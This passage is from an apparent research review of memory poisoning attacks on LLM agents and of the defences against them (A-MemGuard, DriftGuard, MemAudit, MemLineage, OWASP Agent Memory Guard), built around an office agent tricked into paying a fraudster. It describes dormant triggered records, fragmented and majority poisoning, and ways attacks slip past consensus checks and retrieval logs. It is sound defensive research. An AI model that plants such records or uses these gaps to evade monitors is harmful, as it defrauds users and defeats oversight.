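No level was hardest for every defence. The consistency check worked best on single records, as the argument implies, but the language model judge was about as effective against dormant records as against single ones, and the novelty filter was far more effective against combined records than against single ones.

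This is probably because harm and evidence of harm can appear at different times. A dormant record takes effect later, but it may state its trigger condition openly or conflict with an existing rule when the agent first proposes to save it. With combined records, the earlier fragments are already in memory when the last one arrives, so a check that reread related entries then could in principle detect their combined effect. The benchmark's consistency check can't do this because it compares a new entry with one trusted entry at a time.

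A narrower version of the argument holds. If a genuine notice and a fraudulent one have the same wording and apparent source, and the memory is the same in both cases, a deterministic check must either reject both or store both. This limit exists because the check lacks information about truth and authority. Delay does not cause it, so it applies equally to a false statement that would do harm in the very next request. Aegis missed all 360 statements of that kind.

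This suggests that write-time screening can catch logic bombs with explicit triggers but will often miss those with implicit ones. Even for explicit triggers, the results so far don't measure how many of the bookkeeper's standing orders a check would reject.

On average across the write-time defences, 47% of dormant records entered memory, reached the agent's context and pushed the answer towards the attacker's target, compared with 26% of single records. The defences therefore do have a blind spot, but its size depends on the defence and on how many genuine entries the user can tolerate losing.

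### Existing memories and a health-record agent

The consistency check depends on correct information already being in memory. That information might also protect an agent without any check, by competing with the planted entries. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, January 2026) tested this with an agent that answers clinicians' questions about patient records. All its users share one memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who uses MINJA's query-only method to try to make the agent return another patient's data.

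When the memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of tests on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. After the researchers added six legitimate records, two of them about the targeted patient, the success rates fell to 7% and 0%, respectively. On GPT-4o-mini, the agent mostly retrieved the legitimate records instead of the planted ones. Llama's memory still accepted nearly all the planted content, but the model followed the correct examples.

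The protection weakened when the agent retrieved more records for each question. As the number of records rose from three to ten, the attack's success rate increased from 6% to 38% on GPT-4o-mini and from 0% to 27% on Llama. The experiment used one pair of patients and one question, with 50 variants of the attack. The agent matched questions to records by counting character differences, which favours records with nearly identical wording.

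In *MemPoison*, increasing the history from 50 to 500 records lowered the corruption rate by 11 to 25 percentage points, but 39–44% of tests still ended in corruption. Clean accuracy fell by 1 to 8 points because the larger history also made useful records harder to find. With a different retrieval method, the corruption rate at 500 records was about 21%. Sunil and colleagues suggest that the millions of records in a real hospital system would make the attack very hard, but these larger tests give less reason for confidence.

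In Karunanidhi's test, a false entry ranked first for every question, even though each question had a history of roughly 250 genuine exchanges. The attacker knew the questions in advance and used similar wording. Existing memories that closely match the request protect much better than a large number of unrelated records.

Sunil and colleagues also evaluated a defence that combines moderation and sanitisation. Moderation checks the user's request and the agent's output for suspicious phrases and dangerous code. Sanitisation then gives each proposed memory entry a trust score from 0 to 1, stores only those with high scores, and lowers the scores as entries age. They tested the defence with 101 attack queries on two models.

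| Result | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed entries that reached sanitisation | 23 | 151 |
| Rejected | 23 | 69 |
| Stored | 0 | 82 |
| Poisoned entries among those stored | 0 | 54 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the defence stored no entries, so no poisoned ones entered the memory. With Gemini, it stored 82 entries, 54 of them poisoned, and gave them all a perfect score of 1.0, so no later threshold on that score could have separated the poisoned entries from the 28 harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the defence measured the model's confidence rather than the entry's safety. The score also used the dataset's correct answers, which a hospital wouldn't have for a new question.

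The study doesn't classify the rejected entries as poisoned or harmless, so its results give no detection or false-positive rate. The failures may also be partly due to the settings. *MemPoison* adapted both moderation and sanitisation from this study and chose thresholds using harmless memories, again with a target of losing 15% of them. Moderation alone cut the corruption rate from 63% to 31%, and sanitisation alone cut it to 27%.

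## Finding harmful memories when they are used

On Monday, the false account number looks like any other note about a supplier, and most write-time checks would let the office agent save it. By Thursday, a check can also compare the number with the bookkeeper's request, the other notes the agent has retrieved, and the payment it is about to make. Checking an entry at this point is called use-time detection.

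Some memory entries are harmful only when combined with a particular task. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a note advising an agent to deal with urgent-looking emails first. The advice suits most office mail, but it helps a fraudster whose message claims to be urgent. The paper also cites an earlier benchmark in which language model detectors missed 66% of poisoned memory entries, which often looked harmless on their own.

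*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The researchers trained a model to predict whether a retrieved memory would lead an agent astray. When they withheld the record of what the agent had already done in the task, but still gave the model the memory and the user's request, its average precision on MPBench cases fell from 0.24 to 0.14. Average precision summarises the share of flags that are correct across all thresholds, and random guessing would have scored 0.04.

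Even so, the request doesn't show which account number is genuine, so a use-time check has to infer this by comparing the note with related memories or by testing how the agent behaves without it.

### Comparing related memories

A-MemGuard takes the first approach:

1. **Retrieve.** The agent fetches several memories that match the request, four by default.
2. **Reason from each one.** For each memory, the model explains what it implies for the current task. It then condenses the explanation into a short chain of people, things and the relations between them.
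3. **Find the consensus.** A language model acting as a judge reads all the chains and writes a plan that reflects the most common or most coherent reasoning.
4. **Remove outliers.** The judge compares each chain with that plan. If a chain is inconsistent with it, the software leaves the memory behind it out of the agent's context.
5. **Keep a lesson.** The software saves the rejected chain in a separate store. Before the agent acts, the software looks there for chains that resemble the agent's plan, and if it finds any, the agent has to reconsider.

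This is similar to answering from each retrieved document separately, except that A-MemGuard compares lines of reasoning instead of final answers.

Suppose the office agent retrieves four notes about paying the timber supplier. Three come from earlier payments and list the supplier's real account, while the fourth lists the fraudster's. The fourth is the outlier, so the software removes it and the agent pays the right account.

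However, like the consistency check on new entries, A-MemGuard would probably reject an accurate note that the supplier had changed banks. It would then store the correct reasoning as a mistake to avoid, so one false alarm could interfere with later payments. If only one note gives an account number, A-MemGuard has nothing to compare it with.

### A-MemGuard's results and costs

According to the abstract of *A-MemGuard* on the website of the machine learning conference ICML 2026, the defence cuts attack success rates by over 95%. The paper's main tests show a drop that large at only one stage of one task. When an agent answered questions about health records, the share of tests in which poisoned memories got through retrieval fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The share in which the attack succeeded from start to finish fell by less.

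The table below shows these end-to-end rates and the agents' accuracy on ordinary questions. Each cell gives the figure without the defence, then with it. DPR and REALM are two retrieval methods.

| Model and retrieval method | Attacks: health records | Attacks: general questions | Accuracy: health records | Accuracy: general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 36.0% → 23.3% | 83.0% → 71.3% | 63.0% → 76.7% |
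| Llama 3.1 8B, DPR | 100% → 36.2% | 48.1% → 42.9% | 62.5% → 63.8% | 51.9% → 66.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 12.8% | 28.2% → 18.0% | 76.6% → 75.1% | 71.1% → 77.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REALM | 100% → 6.4% | 53.8% → 34.4% | 48.9% → 39.2% | 59.5% → 54.2% |

Attacks still succeeded in 36% of tests even though poisoned memories got through in only 2%. The 36% is an end-to-end figure and may include tasks that went wrong for other reasons. On a separate set of questions, where the attacker poisoned the memory through ordinary queries, the defence cut the attack success rate from about 67% to 26% on GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% on Llama.

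In one of the health-record tests of A-MemGuard, the attack success rate fell from 42% with two retrieved memories to 36% with four and 4% with eight. By contrast, Sunil and colleagues found that an agent without such a check became easier to attack as it retrieved more records. More memories give A-MemGuard a firmer consensus, but the model has to reason from each one separately. With four memories, the defence raised token use on the health-record tasks from about 3,600 to 7,800.

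The store of lessons seems to have helped accuracy more than security. Without it, the attack success rate rose only from 36% to 41%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 64% to 38%.

Wei and colleagues had the language model judge each chain because fixed numerical thresholds worked badly. When they measured how far each chain's vector lay from the group's average, attacks still succeeded in at least 72% of tests at all five thresholds, and a stricter threshold didn't reliably help. With a clustering method, one setting kept out all the poisoned memories but reduced accuracy to 38%, while a looser setting kept accuracy at 64% but let 98% of attacks succeed.

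Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, retested A-MemGuard on newer models and got mixed results. With GPT-5.4-mini, A-MemGuard reduced a backdoor attack's success rate from 100% to 12% on one collection of hospital records, but only to 65% on another. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it reduced the rate from 63% to 12% on the second collection, but only from 80% to 62% on general questions.

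The researchers who ran the retest had an interest in the outcome because they were evaluating a rival defence, DREAM. DREAM adds small random changes to each entry's vector, looks for entries that respond unusually, and gradually lowers their weight in retrieval. It cut the same backdoor attack to about 2% on the collection where A-MemGuard left it at 65%, and it took less than half as long to run.

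### When most of the related memories are poisoned

A-MemGuard assumes that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious. However, the consensus depends on the few memories retrieved for the task, not on the whole store. If three of the four notes about the timber supplier are false, the agent's thousands of accurate notes about other things won't affect the consensus.

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports that A-MemGuard stopped none of the attacks in a test on health records once consistent poisoned entries formed the majority. Liu and colleagues varied the number of poisoned memories from 4 to 64 and found that A-MemGuard offered only partial protection, particularly at the higher numbers.

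One result doesn't fit this pattern. Pan and colleagues tested an adapted version of A-MemGuard against an attack that poisoned three memories per task, with an agent that retrieved four at a time. On one benchmark, the defense still cut the attack's success rate from 47% to 10%. This is probably because the judge's instructions let it choose the most coherent reasoning as well as count votes, and this attack used openly worded orders, which a judge could reject even when they were in the majority. It would not have that reason to reject consistent, plausible entries.

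Deshmukh and Das argue in *MemShield* that defences should look at metadata as well as content, because coordinated attacks leave signs in the metadata. Their defence also runs when memories are retrieved.

### Rerunning the task without a memory

Instead of comparing memories, an investigator can test their effects by removing or neutralising one retrieved memory, running the task again, and checking whether the agent acts differently. This is called causal attribution. *MemPoison* used the same idea to measure the influence of planted entries, but its researchers already knew which entries they had planted.

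In the furniture maker's office, the investigator would repeat Thursday's request without the note about the new account. If the agent then paid the genuine account, the note caused the wrong payment. If it still paid the fraudster, the false account number must also have come from somewhere else.

Useful memories also influence an agent's behaviour, so influence alone doesn't show that a memory is harmful. Removing the genuine account number, for example, would change what the agent does. The test therefore needs to measure whether removing a memory improves the agent's behaviour. It also needs repeated runs, since a language model may act differently on the same input.

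### Auditing the memory after an incident

MemAudit, from Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, applies this test after an agent has done something harmful:

1. **Collect the harmful events.** For each one, the auditor records the request, the agent's output and the memories it retrieved. If the system kept no log of the memories, the auditor repeats the retrieval.
2. **Measure influence.** The auditor removes one retrieved memory, runs the task again and subtracts the new harm score from the original one. It does this for every retrieved memory and adds up the results over all the events.
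3. **Look for contradictions.** A separate language model compares each memory with others on similar subjects. Memories that conflict with close neighbours get a higher anomaly score.
4. **Rank and delete.** After putting both scores on a common scale, the auditor combines them and deletes the memories at the top of the list.

The combined score is

*D* = 0.6*I* + 0.4*A*

where *I* is the influence and *A* is the anomaly score. Suppose the false account number and the genuine one are both in memory. They contradict each other, so both might have an *A* of 0.5. Removing the false number prevents the fraud and gives it an *I* of 1, whereas removing the genuine number prevents nothing and gives it an *I* of 0. The false note scores 0.8 and the genuine one 0.2. The contradiction shows that something is wrong, but only the rerun shows which note to delete.

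The tests used an attack that planted memories through ordinary queries. On a question-answering task, the audit cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 0% with GPT-4o, from 50% to 0% with GPT-4o-mini and from 70% to 10% with DeepSeek. On a shopping task, it cut rates of 80–83% to 0% with all three models. Deleting the same number of memories at random had almost no effect. An audit that used only influence left success rates of 28–48%, and one that used only contradictions left 32–50%.

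Those results depend on the weights. When the researchers raised the weight on influence from 0.6 to 0.8, the attack succeeded in 19–40% of cases. They tried the different weights on the same tasks, so the success rates of zero may partly reflect a setting that happened to suit those tasks.

Poisoned memories made up 15% or 20% of the store in those tests. At 25%, attacks on the question-answering task still succeeded 40–70% of the time after the audit, barely less often than before. On the shopping task, attack success rates were back to 80–87% when 24% of the memories were poisoned. Tan and colleagues explain that poisoned memories begin to reinforce one another. Removing one changes little because others cause the same harm, and they no longer contradict their neighbours because many of those are poisoned too. At that point, the researchers recommend restoring an earlier version of the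 memory.

Recognizing harm would also be harder in a real audit than in the tests. The paper assumes that the auditor doesn't know the attacker's goal, but its harm scores measure exactly the outcome that the attacker wanted. The furniture maker would first have to notice a problem and then decide what counts as harm, which is easy for a payment to the wrong account and much harder for a slightly worse choice of supplier. The paper doesn't report how many harmless memories the audit deleted.

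Rerunning takes time, too. Ten harmful events with five retrieved memories each would require 50 reruns. That is acceptable in an investigation, but repeating a task for every memory would take too long when a bookkeeper is waiting for a payment. The reruns would also have to run in a copy of the system, or they might send real payments.

### DriftGuard's reruns and four-part score

DriftGuard does the reruns in advance and trains a model on the results to predict what a rerun would show. The live agent then needs only the prediction and doesn't have to do reruns itself.

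In the preparation stage, the software pauses a training task just before an action and saves the state of the agent and its tools. It continues the task from that state twice, first with the retrieved memories unchanged, and then after GPT-5.6 Sol has rewritten one of them to remove any suspected harmful instruction while keeping the useful facts. Comparing the two continuations gives a score with four parts, each 0 or 1.

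| Part of the score | When it is 1 | Office example |
|---|---|---|
| Action change | The next action uses a different tool, different details or different steps after the rewrite | The payment goes to another account |
| Attack removal | An attack that had succeeded no longer does | The fraudster gets nothing |
| Violation removal | The agent no longer breaks a rule that it had broken | It no longer pays an unapproved account |
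| Task recovery | A task that had failed now succeeds | The supplier gets its money |

The last three parts count only improvements, so task recovery stays at 0 if the rewrite causes a successful task to fail. Action change counts any difference that matters to the task, whether or not it is an improvement.

Because agents behave somewhat unpredictably, Pan and colleagues repeat each comparison three times and take a majority vote on each part. With four retrieved memories, this requires about 15 partial runs for every action in a training task, three with the original memories and twelve with one of them rewritten. Going from one repeat to three improved detection slightly, and further repeats brought no clear improvement.

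They then train a language model with 7 billion parameters to predict the four parts. Its input is the user's request, the agent's actions so far, the memory in question, the other retrieved memories, and a description of what the task requires and allows. The input doesn't include the action the agent is planning or anything that happens afterwards. The model outputs four probabilities, and the highest is the memory's risk score.

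When a score reaches the threshold, GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites the memory before the agent reads it. The software repeats the check before every action.

The method's designers acknowledge that it can miss harm caused by a combination of memories, because it considers one memory at a time. *MemForm*, from a different group (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026), shows a related difficulty in which an agent learns harmful behaviour from entirely genuine experiences, depending on which ones it keeps or the order in which it condenses them into memory. A rerun might identify the resulting rule as the cause of the harm, but every record behind the rule would be true.

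### How many of the flags are correct

Pan and colleagues compared DriftGuard with leading language models that received the same information and estimated the same four probabilities. The best of these was Claude Opus 5 with labelled examples in its prompt. The next table shows both methods' detection rates for an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna when each method wrongly flags 10% of harmless memories. The last column is calculated from the others.

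| Test set | Share of memories that are harmful | Detection rate: Claude Opus 5 | Detection rate: DriftGuard | Share of DriftGuard's flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only attack, health-records agent | 6.42% | 53.2% | 66.8% | 31% |
| Backdoor attack, driving agent | 10.63% | 56.2% | 72.6% | 46% |
| MPBench, six classes of attack | 4.12% | 39.8% | 55.2% | 19% |

To see where the 19% comes from, take 10,000 retrieved memories from the MPBench test.

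- 412 are harmful. At a detection rate of 55.17%, DriftGuard flags about 227 of them and misses 185.
- 9,588 are harmless. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it wrongly flags about 959.
- Of the 1,186 flags, 227 are correct, or about 19%.

This is much better than random flagging, which would be right 4% of the time, but four in five flags are still wrong. If only one in 1,000 retrieved memories were harmful, about 0.5% of flags would be correct at the same detection and false-positive rates.

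"Harmful" here refers to memories that changed the agent's behaviour in the reruns, not to everything an attacker planted. A dormant note counts as harmless on Tuesday, when the agent retrieves it for an unrelated task, and as harmful on Thursday, when the trigger occurs. This definition suits checking whether the agent can safely use a memory now. It is less suitable for deciding what to delete, because a note with a low score on Tuesday may not be safe to keep.

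### Results in live use

The detection tests only involved sorting memories into harmful and harmless. In a second set of experiments, Pan and colleagues ran DriftGuard while agents worked on three benchmarks. Mem2ActBench tests tool use that depends on remembered facts, STATE-Bench consists of long workflows, and DBBench of database operations. The attacks used openly worded orders, invented records of past tasks, or dormant memories.

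DriftGuard was compared with three other defences. The first was the adapted version of A-MemGuard. The second was an auditor that scored each memory with GPT-5.6 Sol and used the same rewriting step as DriftGuard. The third was SMSR, which runs the agent repeatedly with some memories altered and excludes any memory whose removal changes the agent's usual action.

The table shows the results for dormant memories. Each cell lists the attack success rate, followed by the share of the user's tasks that the agent completed.

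| Defence | Mem2ActBench | STATE-Bench | DBBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% / 11.5% | 23.4% / 45.7% | 35.8% / 42.5% |
| SMSR | 52.7% / 24.3% | 18.5% / 47.2% | 27.6% / 45.8% |
| Auditor | 13.9% / 39.5% | 11.0% / 49.4% | 12.5% / 52.7% |
| A-MemGuard | 11.7% / 42.7% | 9.5% / 50.8% | 10.5% / 55.5% |
| DriftGuard | 3.3% / 56.1% | 6.2% / 54.0% | 5.5% / 60.3% |

DriftGuard also did best against the other two kinds of attack. Across all nine combinations of attack and benchmark, the average attack success rate was 35.7% with no defence, 9.7% with A-MemGuard and 5.2% with DriftGuard.

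These are good results for dormant memories, which were the hardest for many write-time checks. The delay matters less at this stage because the trigger is already part of the task when DriftGuard scores the memory. In one example from Mem2ActBench, an agent had to look up a transaction using a stored code. Three of its four retrieved memories contained a planted rule that substituted a different code. DriftGuard scored all three well above the threshold, and the rewriting step removed the rule, so the agent used the right code. SMSR and the auditor both failed on this task.

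SMSR's weak results fit the pattern in MemAudit. If three memories support the same wrong action, removing one may not change the action, and a test that looks for a change will then miss all three. DriftGuard's training labels also come from changing one memory at a time, but its model can learn to recognise the text of such a memory even where a single rerun would show no effect.

None of the three attacks was just a false fact, like the account number in the office agent's notes. Such a fact might also get past the rewriting step, because GPT-5.6 Sol is instructed to remove harmful instructions and conditional rules but keep harmless facts, and a false account number looks like any other. If the rewrite left the number unchanged during preparation, the reruns would show no difference and the model would learn to treat such notes as safe. Even if the live system flagged the note, the rewritten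 version could still contain the fraudster's account number.

### Running cost

Pan and colleagues measured the added cost per task on 100 tasks.

| Defence | Added time | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SMSR | 17.2 seconds | 1,842 |
| Auditor | 8.5 seconds | 3,127 |
| A-MemGuard | 6.2 seconds | 2,603 |
| DriftGuard | 1.5 seconds | 986 |

Rewriting accounts for about 80% of the time DriftGuard adds, and scoring for about 20%. Running the counterfactual tasks live would take roughly 20 times as long. These figures exclude the preparation stage, which a firm would have to repeat if its tasks or tools changed enough to make the predictions unreliable.

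### Choosing a threshold

For the live system, Pan and colleagues chose a threshold for each benchmark on separate validation data, rather than using the 10% false-positive rate from the detection tests. They aimed for the best balance between precision and detection rate, which gave thresholds of 0.033 for Mem2ActBench, 0.081 for STATE-Bench and 0.093 for DBBench. The note with a risk score of 0.11 would therefore be rewritten on all three, although that score indicates it is probably harmless.

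A low threshold can make sense when a missed attack costs far more than an unnecessary rewrite. If *p* is the probability that a memory is harmful, rewriting is worthwhile when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *M*)

where *R* is the cost of altering a useful memory and *M* is the cost of missing a harmful one. Suppose that altering a useful note costs the furniture maker £50 in wasted time and a fraudulent payment costs £5,000. The threshold should then be about 0.01. For notes that affect only the wording of emails, where the two costs might be equal, it should be 0.5.

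This calculation works only if a score of 0.01 means a 1% chance of harm. Pan and colleagues don't show that it does, and the threefold difference between their thresholds suggests that a setting from one workplace wouldn't transfer reliably to another. When they lowered the threshold to near zero, the software rewrote almost every memory and the agents completed far fewer tasks. When they raised it above the chosen range, attacks soon began to succeed again.

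A firm would therefore need labelled examples from its own work, including examples of attacks. The furniture maker is unlikely to have recorded many real attacks, so it would have to rely on simulated ones.

### Training on known attacks

DriftGuard was trained and tested on different tasks, but in each detection test both sets of tasks came from the same benchmark and involved the same kinds of attack. The live system's model was also trained on data for the three live benchmarks. The language models DriftGuard was compared with had at most a few examples in their prompts. Part of DriftGuard's lead may therefore come from training on similar attacks rather than from a better general method for predicting how memories affect behaviour.

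DriftGuard may also have learned surface features of MPBench's templates, like those that Kumar and Sahaym found in poisoned documents. Training it on some kinds of attack and testing it on another would be more informative, but Pan and colleagues don't report such a test. They also warn that the rewriting step may not be safe against attacks unlike those in the study.

### Altering useful memories

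Rewriting a flagged memory can keep useful information that deleting it would lose. If a note contains the timber supplier's delivery days and a planted rule about payments, the rewriting step can remove the rule and keep the delivery days. This probably explains part of the improvement in completed tasks, although the auditor used the same step and produced a smaller improvement.

The software can also rewrite harmless memories. If its false-positive rate is 10% and its errors are independent, an agent that retrieves four harmless notes has about a 34% chance of having at least one rewritten. Over a task with several actions, the software would probably alter something useful. The change will often be trivial, but an agent that loses an order number or an exception to a rule could make a mistake that no attacker intended.

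Standing orders are especially at risk of being removed, because the rewriting step is instructed to remove conditional rules. The bookkeeper's instruction to email the accounts desk whenever an invoice lacks an order number is one such rule. The model may also learn during training to treat genuine standing orders as harmful, because the action-change part of the score is 1 if rewriting one changes what the agent does. Pan and colleagues discard comparisons in which the rewrite damages the legitimate task, which should exclude some of these cases, but they don't test standing orders separately.

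They also don't report how many harmless memories the live system rewrote or how it performed when nobody was attacking. Every live test included poisoned memories, so an increase in completed tasks mostly reflects recovery from attacks. The furniture maker's agent would face no attack on most days. To find out how much harm the defence does on those days, the firm could run it in the background for a few weeks while the agent keeps using the original notes, and have the bookkeeper review its proposed rewrites.

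## Tracing where a memory came from

Most of the checks described so far judge a memory entry by its content or its effects. A defender can also examine the entry's provenance, a record of where it came from and how it got into the memory. In the case of the note with the timber supplier's account number, provenance can show the furniture maker who wrote the note and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the number is true.

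### What a signature proves

Software can use a digital signature to check who wrote an entry and whether it has been changed. Each writer signs its entries with a private key, and others check the signatures with the writer's public key. A signature depends on the exact content of the entry, so changing one digit of an account number makes the signature invalid.

Suppose the office agent signs the note it saves on Monday. On Thursday, before making the payment, the software checks the signature and finds it valid, since the agent did write the note and nobody has changed it. The money still goes to the fraudster because the number was already false when the agent copied it from the price list. The signature would have helped only if someone had broken into the memory and replaced a genuine number.

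Knowing that the agent wrote the note is also of limited use, because a fraudster supplied the content. To discover that, the firm needs a record of what the agent was reading at the time.

### What MemLineage attaches to an entry

*MemLineage* keeps such a record. Some of its fields are hashes, short codes that change if the underlying data changes. The record for Monday's note might include an identifier, the time of writing, and the following information.

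| Field | Monday's note |
|---|---|
| Writer | The office agent |
| Source data | A hash of the price list |
| Context | A hash of what the model had before it when it wrote the note |
| Parents | The price list and the bookkeeper's request, each with a weight from 0 to 1 |
| Trust level | External |
| Signature | Made with the agent's private key, covering all the other fields |

The parents are the entries that were in the context when the agent wrote the new one, and the weights estimate how much each influenced it. These links form the entry's lineage. The software also adds each entry to an append-only log. Deleting an entry adds a marker to the log, so nobody can remove one without leaving a trace.

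There are four trust levels: 0 for trusted content, 1 for content derived from trusted entries, 2 for content derived from untrusted ones, and 3 for external content such as web pages and outside documents. A derived entry takes the least trusted level among its influential parents:

trust(*c*) = the highest trust(*p*) among parents *p* with weight *w*(*p*, *c*) > *τ*

Here *c* is the new entry and *τ* is a threshold the developer sets. Suppose *τ* is 0.3, the bookkeeper's request has level 0 and weight 0.9, and the price list has level 3 and weight 0.8. Both weights exceed the threshold, so the note gets level 3. If the agent later summarizes the note, the summary also gets level 3.

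Before a sensitive action, such as a payment, a gate checks the trust levels of the memory entries that led to it. It can refuse the action, ask the user, or remove the untrusted entries and let the agent try again. It can also replace a doubtful value with one from an authorised source. On Thursday, the gate would stop the payment to the fraudster.

MemLineage would also stop a payment to the supplier's real new account if the agent had learned the number from a genuine letter. It can detect that a payment is based on an outsider's text, which is a good reason for the bookkeeper to phone the supplier, but it can't determine whether the text is true.

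### Content that the agent stores itself

The main tests compared signatures alone with the full system on three scripted attacks.

| Planted content | No defence | Signatures only | Signatures and lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| An entry from a writer without a registered key | Succeeds | Blocked | Blocked |
| A false record that the agent stored under its own key | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |
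| Outside text that the agent turned into a new entry | Succeeds | Succeeds | Blocked |

Content that goes through the agent's normal write path is harder to catch because the agent signs it like everything else, so a summary of a poisoned document has as valid a signature as a summary of a harmless one. MemLineage's signatures can't detect attacks that arrive this way, but the table shows that its lineage can if the software recorded the link to the outside source. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* states that MemLineage can't detect these attacks, which is true of its signatures but not always of its lineage.

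These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but they are not success rates, because a script determined the agent's behaviour and each case had only one possible outcome. A small test with real models is more informative. In one session, the agent saved a summary of an outside vendor's document to memory, and in the next it retrieved only the summary. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-Codex sent an unauthorised email in 5 of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither sent any. GPT-5.2 never attempted the email, so its results don't show whether the defence works.

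The researchers also ran six banking tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, on an agent deliberately set up to trust records returned by its tools. The attack succeeded in all six tasks both with no defence and with signatures alone, but in none with MemLineage. The agent completed the user's own task in only two of the six cases when the bad payments were only refused, and in four when the attacker's values were replaced with ones from a trusted bill. The benchmark specified which bills to trust, but the furniture maker would have to label its own invoices and supplier records before the agent could use them to replace an attacker's values.

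The running cost is small. Writing an entry took about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking eight retrieved entries took about 0.7.

### What lineage requires of the defender

The software has to record every parent, because MemLineage by default trusts an entry that has no influential parents on record, even if the record is incomplete. A stricter setting refuses sensitive actions based on entries without parents. This closed the gap in a scripted test, but it also blocked a legitimate email that the user had asked the agent to remember. A firm using the stricter setting would need to link such reminders to the user's original request or ask the user to confirm them.

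The threshold also has to be low enough for the longest chain of summaries. Suppose a language model gives the first link a weight of 0.9 and each later link 30% less than the one before, so the weights are 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the external label disappears at the fifth step. Keeping it through all five would require a threshold below 0.22.

Giving every parent a weight of 1 avoids the problem but marks some entries as external when the outside text barely influenced them. If the firm uses a judge, the software should treat a failed call to it as strong influence, because a low weight would remove the warning label.

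### OWASP's Agent Memory Guard

OWASP's *Agent Memory Guard* is an open-source tool that sits between an agent and its memory and screens every read and write. According to its documentation, it checks for:

- changes to fields that the developer has marked as fixed, by comparing them with stored hashes
- attempts to change protected fields
- typical signs of prompt injection
- passwords, personal data and other sensitive information
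- entries of unusual size, and unusually rapid changes.

The developer writes a policy that determines whether the tool allows, redacts, quarantines or blocks each finding. The tool records its decisions and can take snapshots of the memory to restore later.

If the furniture maker enters the supplier's genuine account number as a fixed field, the tool's hashes will reveal any later change to it. The firm must still enter the right number and make the agent take account numbers only from that field, not from its notes. None of the listed checks would show whether a new account number is genuine.

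Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, from June 2026, reports that, in a test, the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks and wrongly flagged none of 15 harmless samples. With so few harmless samples, the actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 20%. The attacks were injections, tampering with protected fields, leaks of sensitive data and oversized entries, so the 92.5% detection rate doesn't measure how well the tool catches plain false statements. The project's leader, Vaishnavi Gudur, calls the current detectors "a first layer".

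### Linking a retrieval to an action

An investigator also needs to know which memories the agent used. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, first posted in June 2026, examines when a log of the agent's tool calls can help identify them.

The study represents a session as a graph whose nodes are memory writes, retrievals, processing steps and actions. An arrow from one node to another means that the second used the first one's output. Each node is labeled with its time and whether it left a logged tool call. In the graph of Thursday's session, the relevant path would run from the agent's search of its notes, through its reasoning, to the payment.

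The log is guaranteed to record a retrieval only if every path from the stored content to the action includes at least one logged retrieval. If the agent can get the account number by searching its memory, but also from a summary that the software loads automatically without logging it, the agent can use the number without leaving a record of a retrieval.

Even when the condition holds, the log contains the nodes and their times but not the arrows between them. It can show that the agent searched its memory and then made a payment, but not that the account number came from the search. To establish that, someone has to compare the retrieved note with the payment details.

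### The measured coverage

The study tested the condition by planting instructions meant to make an agent send information to an outsider. In eight sets of tests, the agent could get these instructions only through a logged memory tool. The table shows how many successful attacks had no logged retrieval beforehand.

| Memory tool and harmful action | Model | Attacks without a logged retrieval | Distinct scenarios | Upper limit on the true rate |
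|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup by name, email | GPT-4.1 | 0 of 28 | 14 | 21.5% |
| Lookup by name, email | GPT-4o | 0 of 30 | 14 | 21.5% |
| Lookup by name, email | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 19 | 12 | 24.3% |
| Lookup by name, email | Qwen2.5-32B | 0 of 24 | 7 | 35.4% |
| Search by meaning, email | GPT-4.1 | 0 of 33 | 14 | 21.5% |
| Search by meaning, email | GPT-4o | 0 of 43 | 13 | 22.8% |
| Lookup by name, document sharing | GPT-4.1 | 0 of 50 | 28 | 12.1% |
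| Lookup by name, document sharing | GPT-4o | 0 of 62 | 33 | 10.4% |

There were no exceptions in 289 successful attacks. Many attacks repeated the same scenario, so the study counts scenarios instead of attacks, which leaves the upper limits on the exception rate fairly high. With no exceptions in *n* scenarios, the limit is 3.84/(*n* + 3.84). Meeting the study's preset target of 10% would have required 35 scenarios, and no set of tests had that many. This matters less than it might because the result follows almost directly from the set-up, where the agent had only one way to get the instruction and so had to use it.

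On GPT-4.1, a trained detector flagged all 39 successful attacks when the agent looked up the planted content itself with a tool call. When the surrounding software retrieved the content and put it in the context without a tool call, 57 of 60 attacks succeeded and the detector flagged none of them.

The log entries were missing in the earlier tests because of how the system delivered the memory, not because the models already had the information and chose to skip the lookup. In a follow-up with Gemini 2.5 Pro, when the planted instruction was in both the context and the memory, the agent retrieved it from memory in all 108 sessions. When it was only in the context, the agent never retrieved it from the original memory, because it wasn't there. The totals were the same for GPT-4.1, although the order of events is uncertain in some of its sessions. The prompts in these tests told the agents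 to consult their memory, so other prompts might produce fewer lookups.

Writes to memory can leave evidence too. In 24 of 28 successful attacks without a logged retrieval, the agent had saved something through a logged call. But the same pattern appeared in 22 of 33 harmless emails. A rule based on writes also caught none of 53 attacks in which neither the write nor the read left a tool call.

### Why the study rejected its detector

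The simplest version of the detector flags any session in which the agent recalls something from memory before sending an email. It caught 1,879 of 1,919 successful attacks and flagged only 40 of 601 failed ones. A more complex version, which uses 19 features of the log, did slightly better. But its training data contained only 22 distinct combinations of those features, and a lookup table of the combinations did as well as the more complex version.

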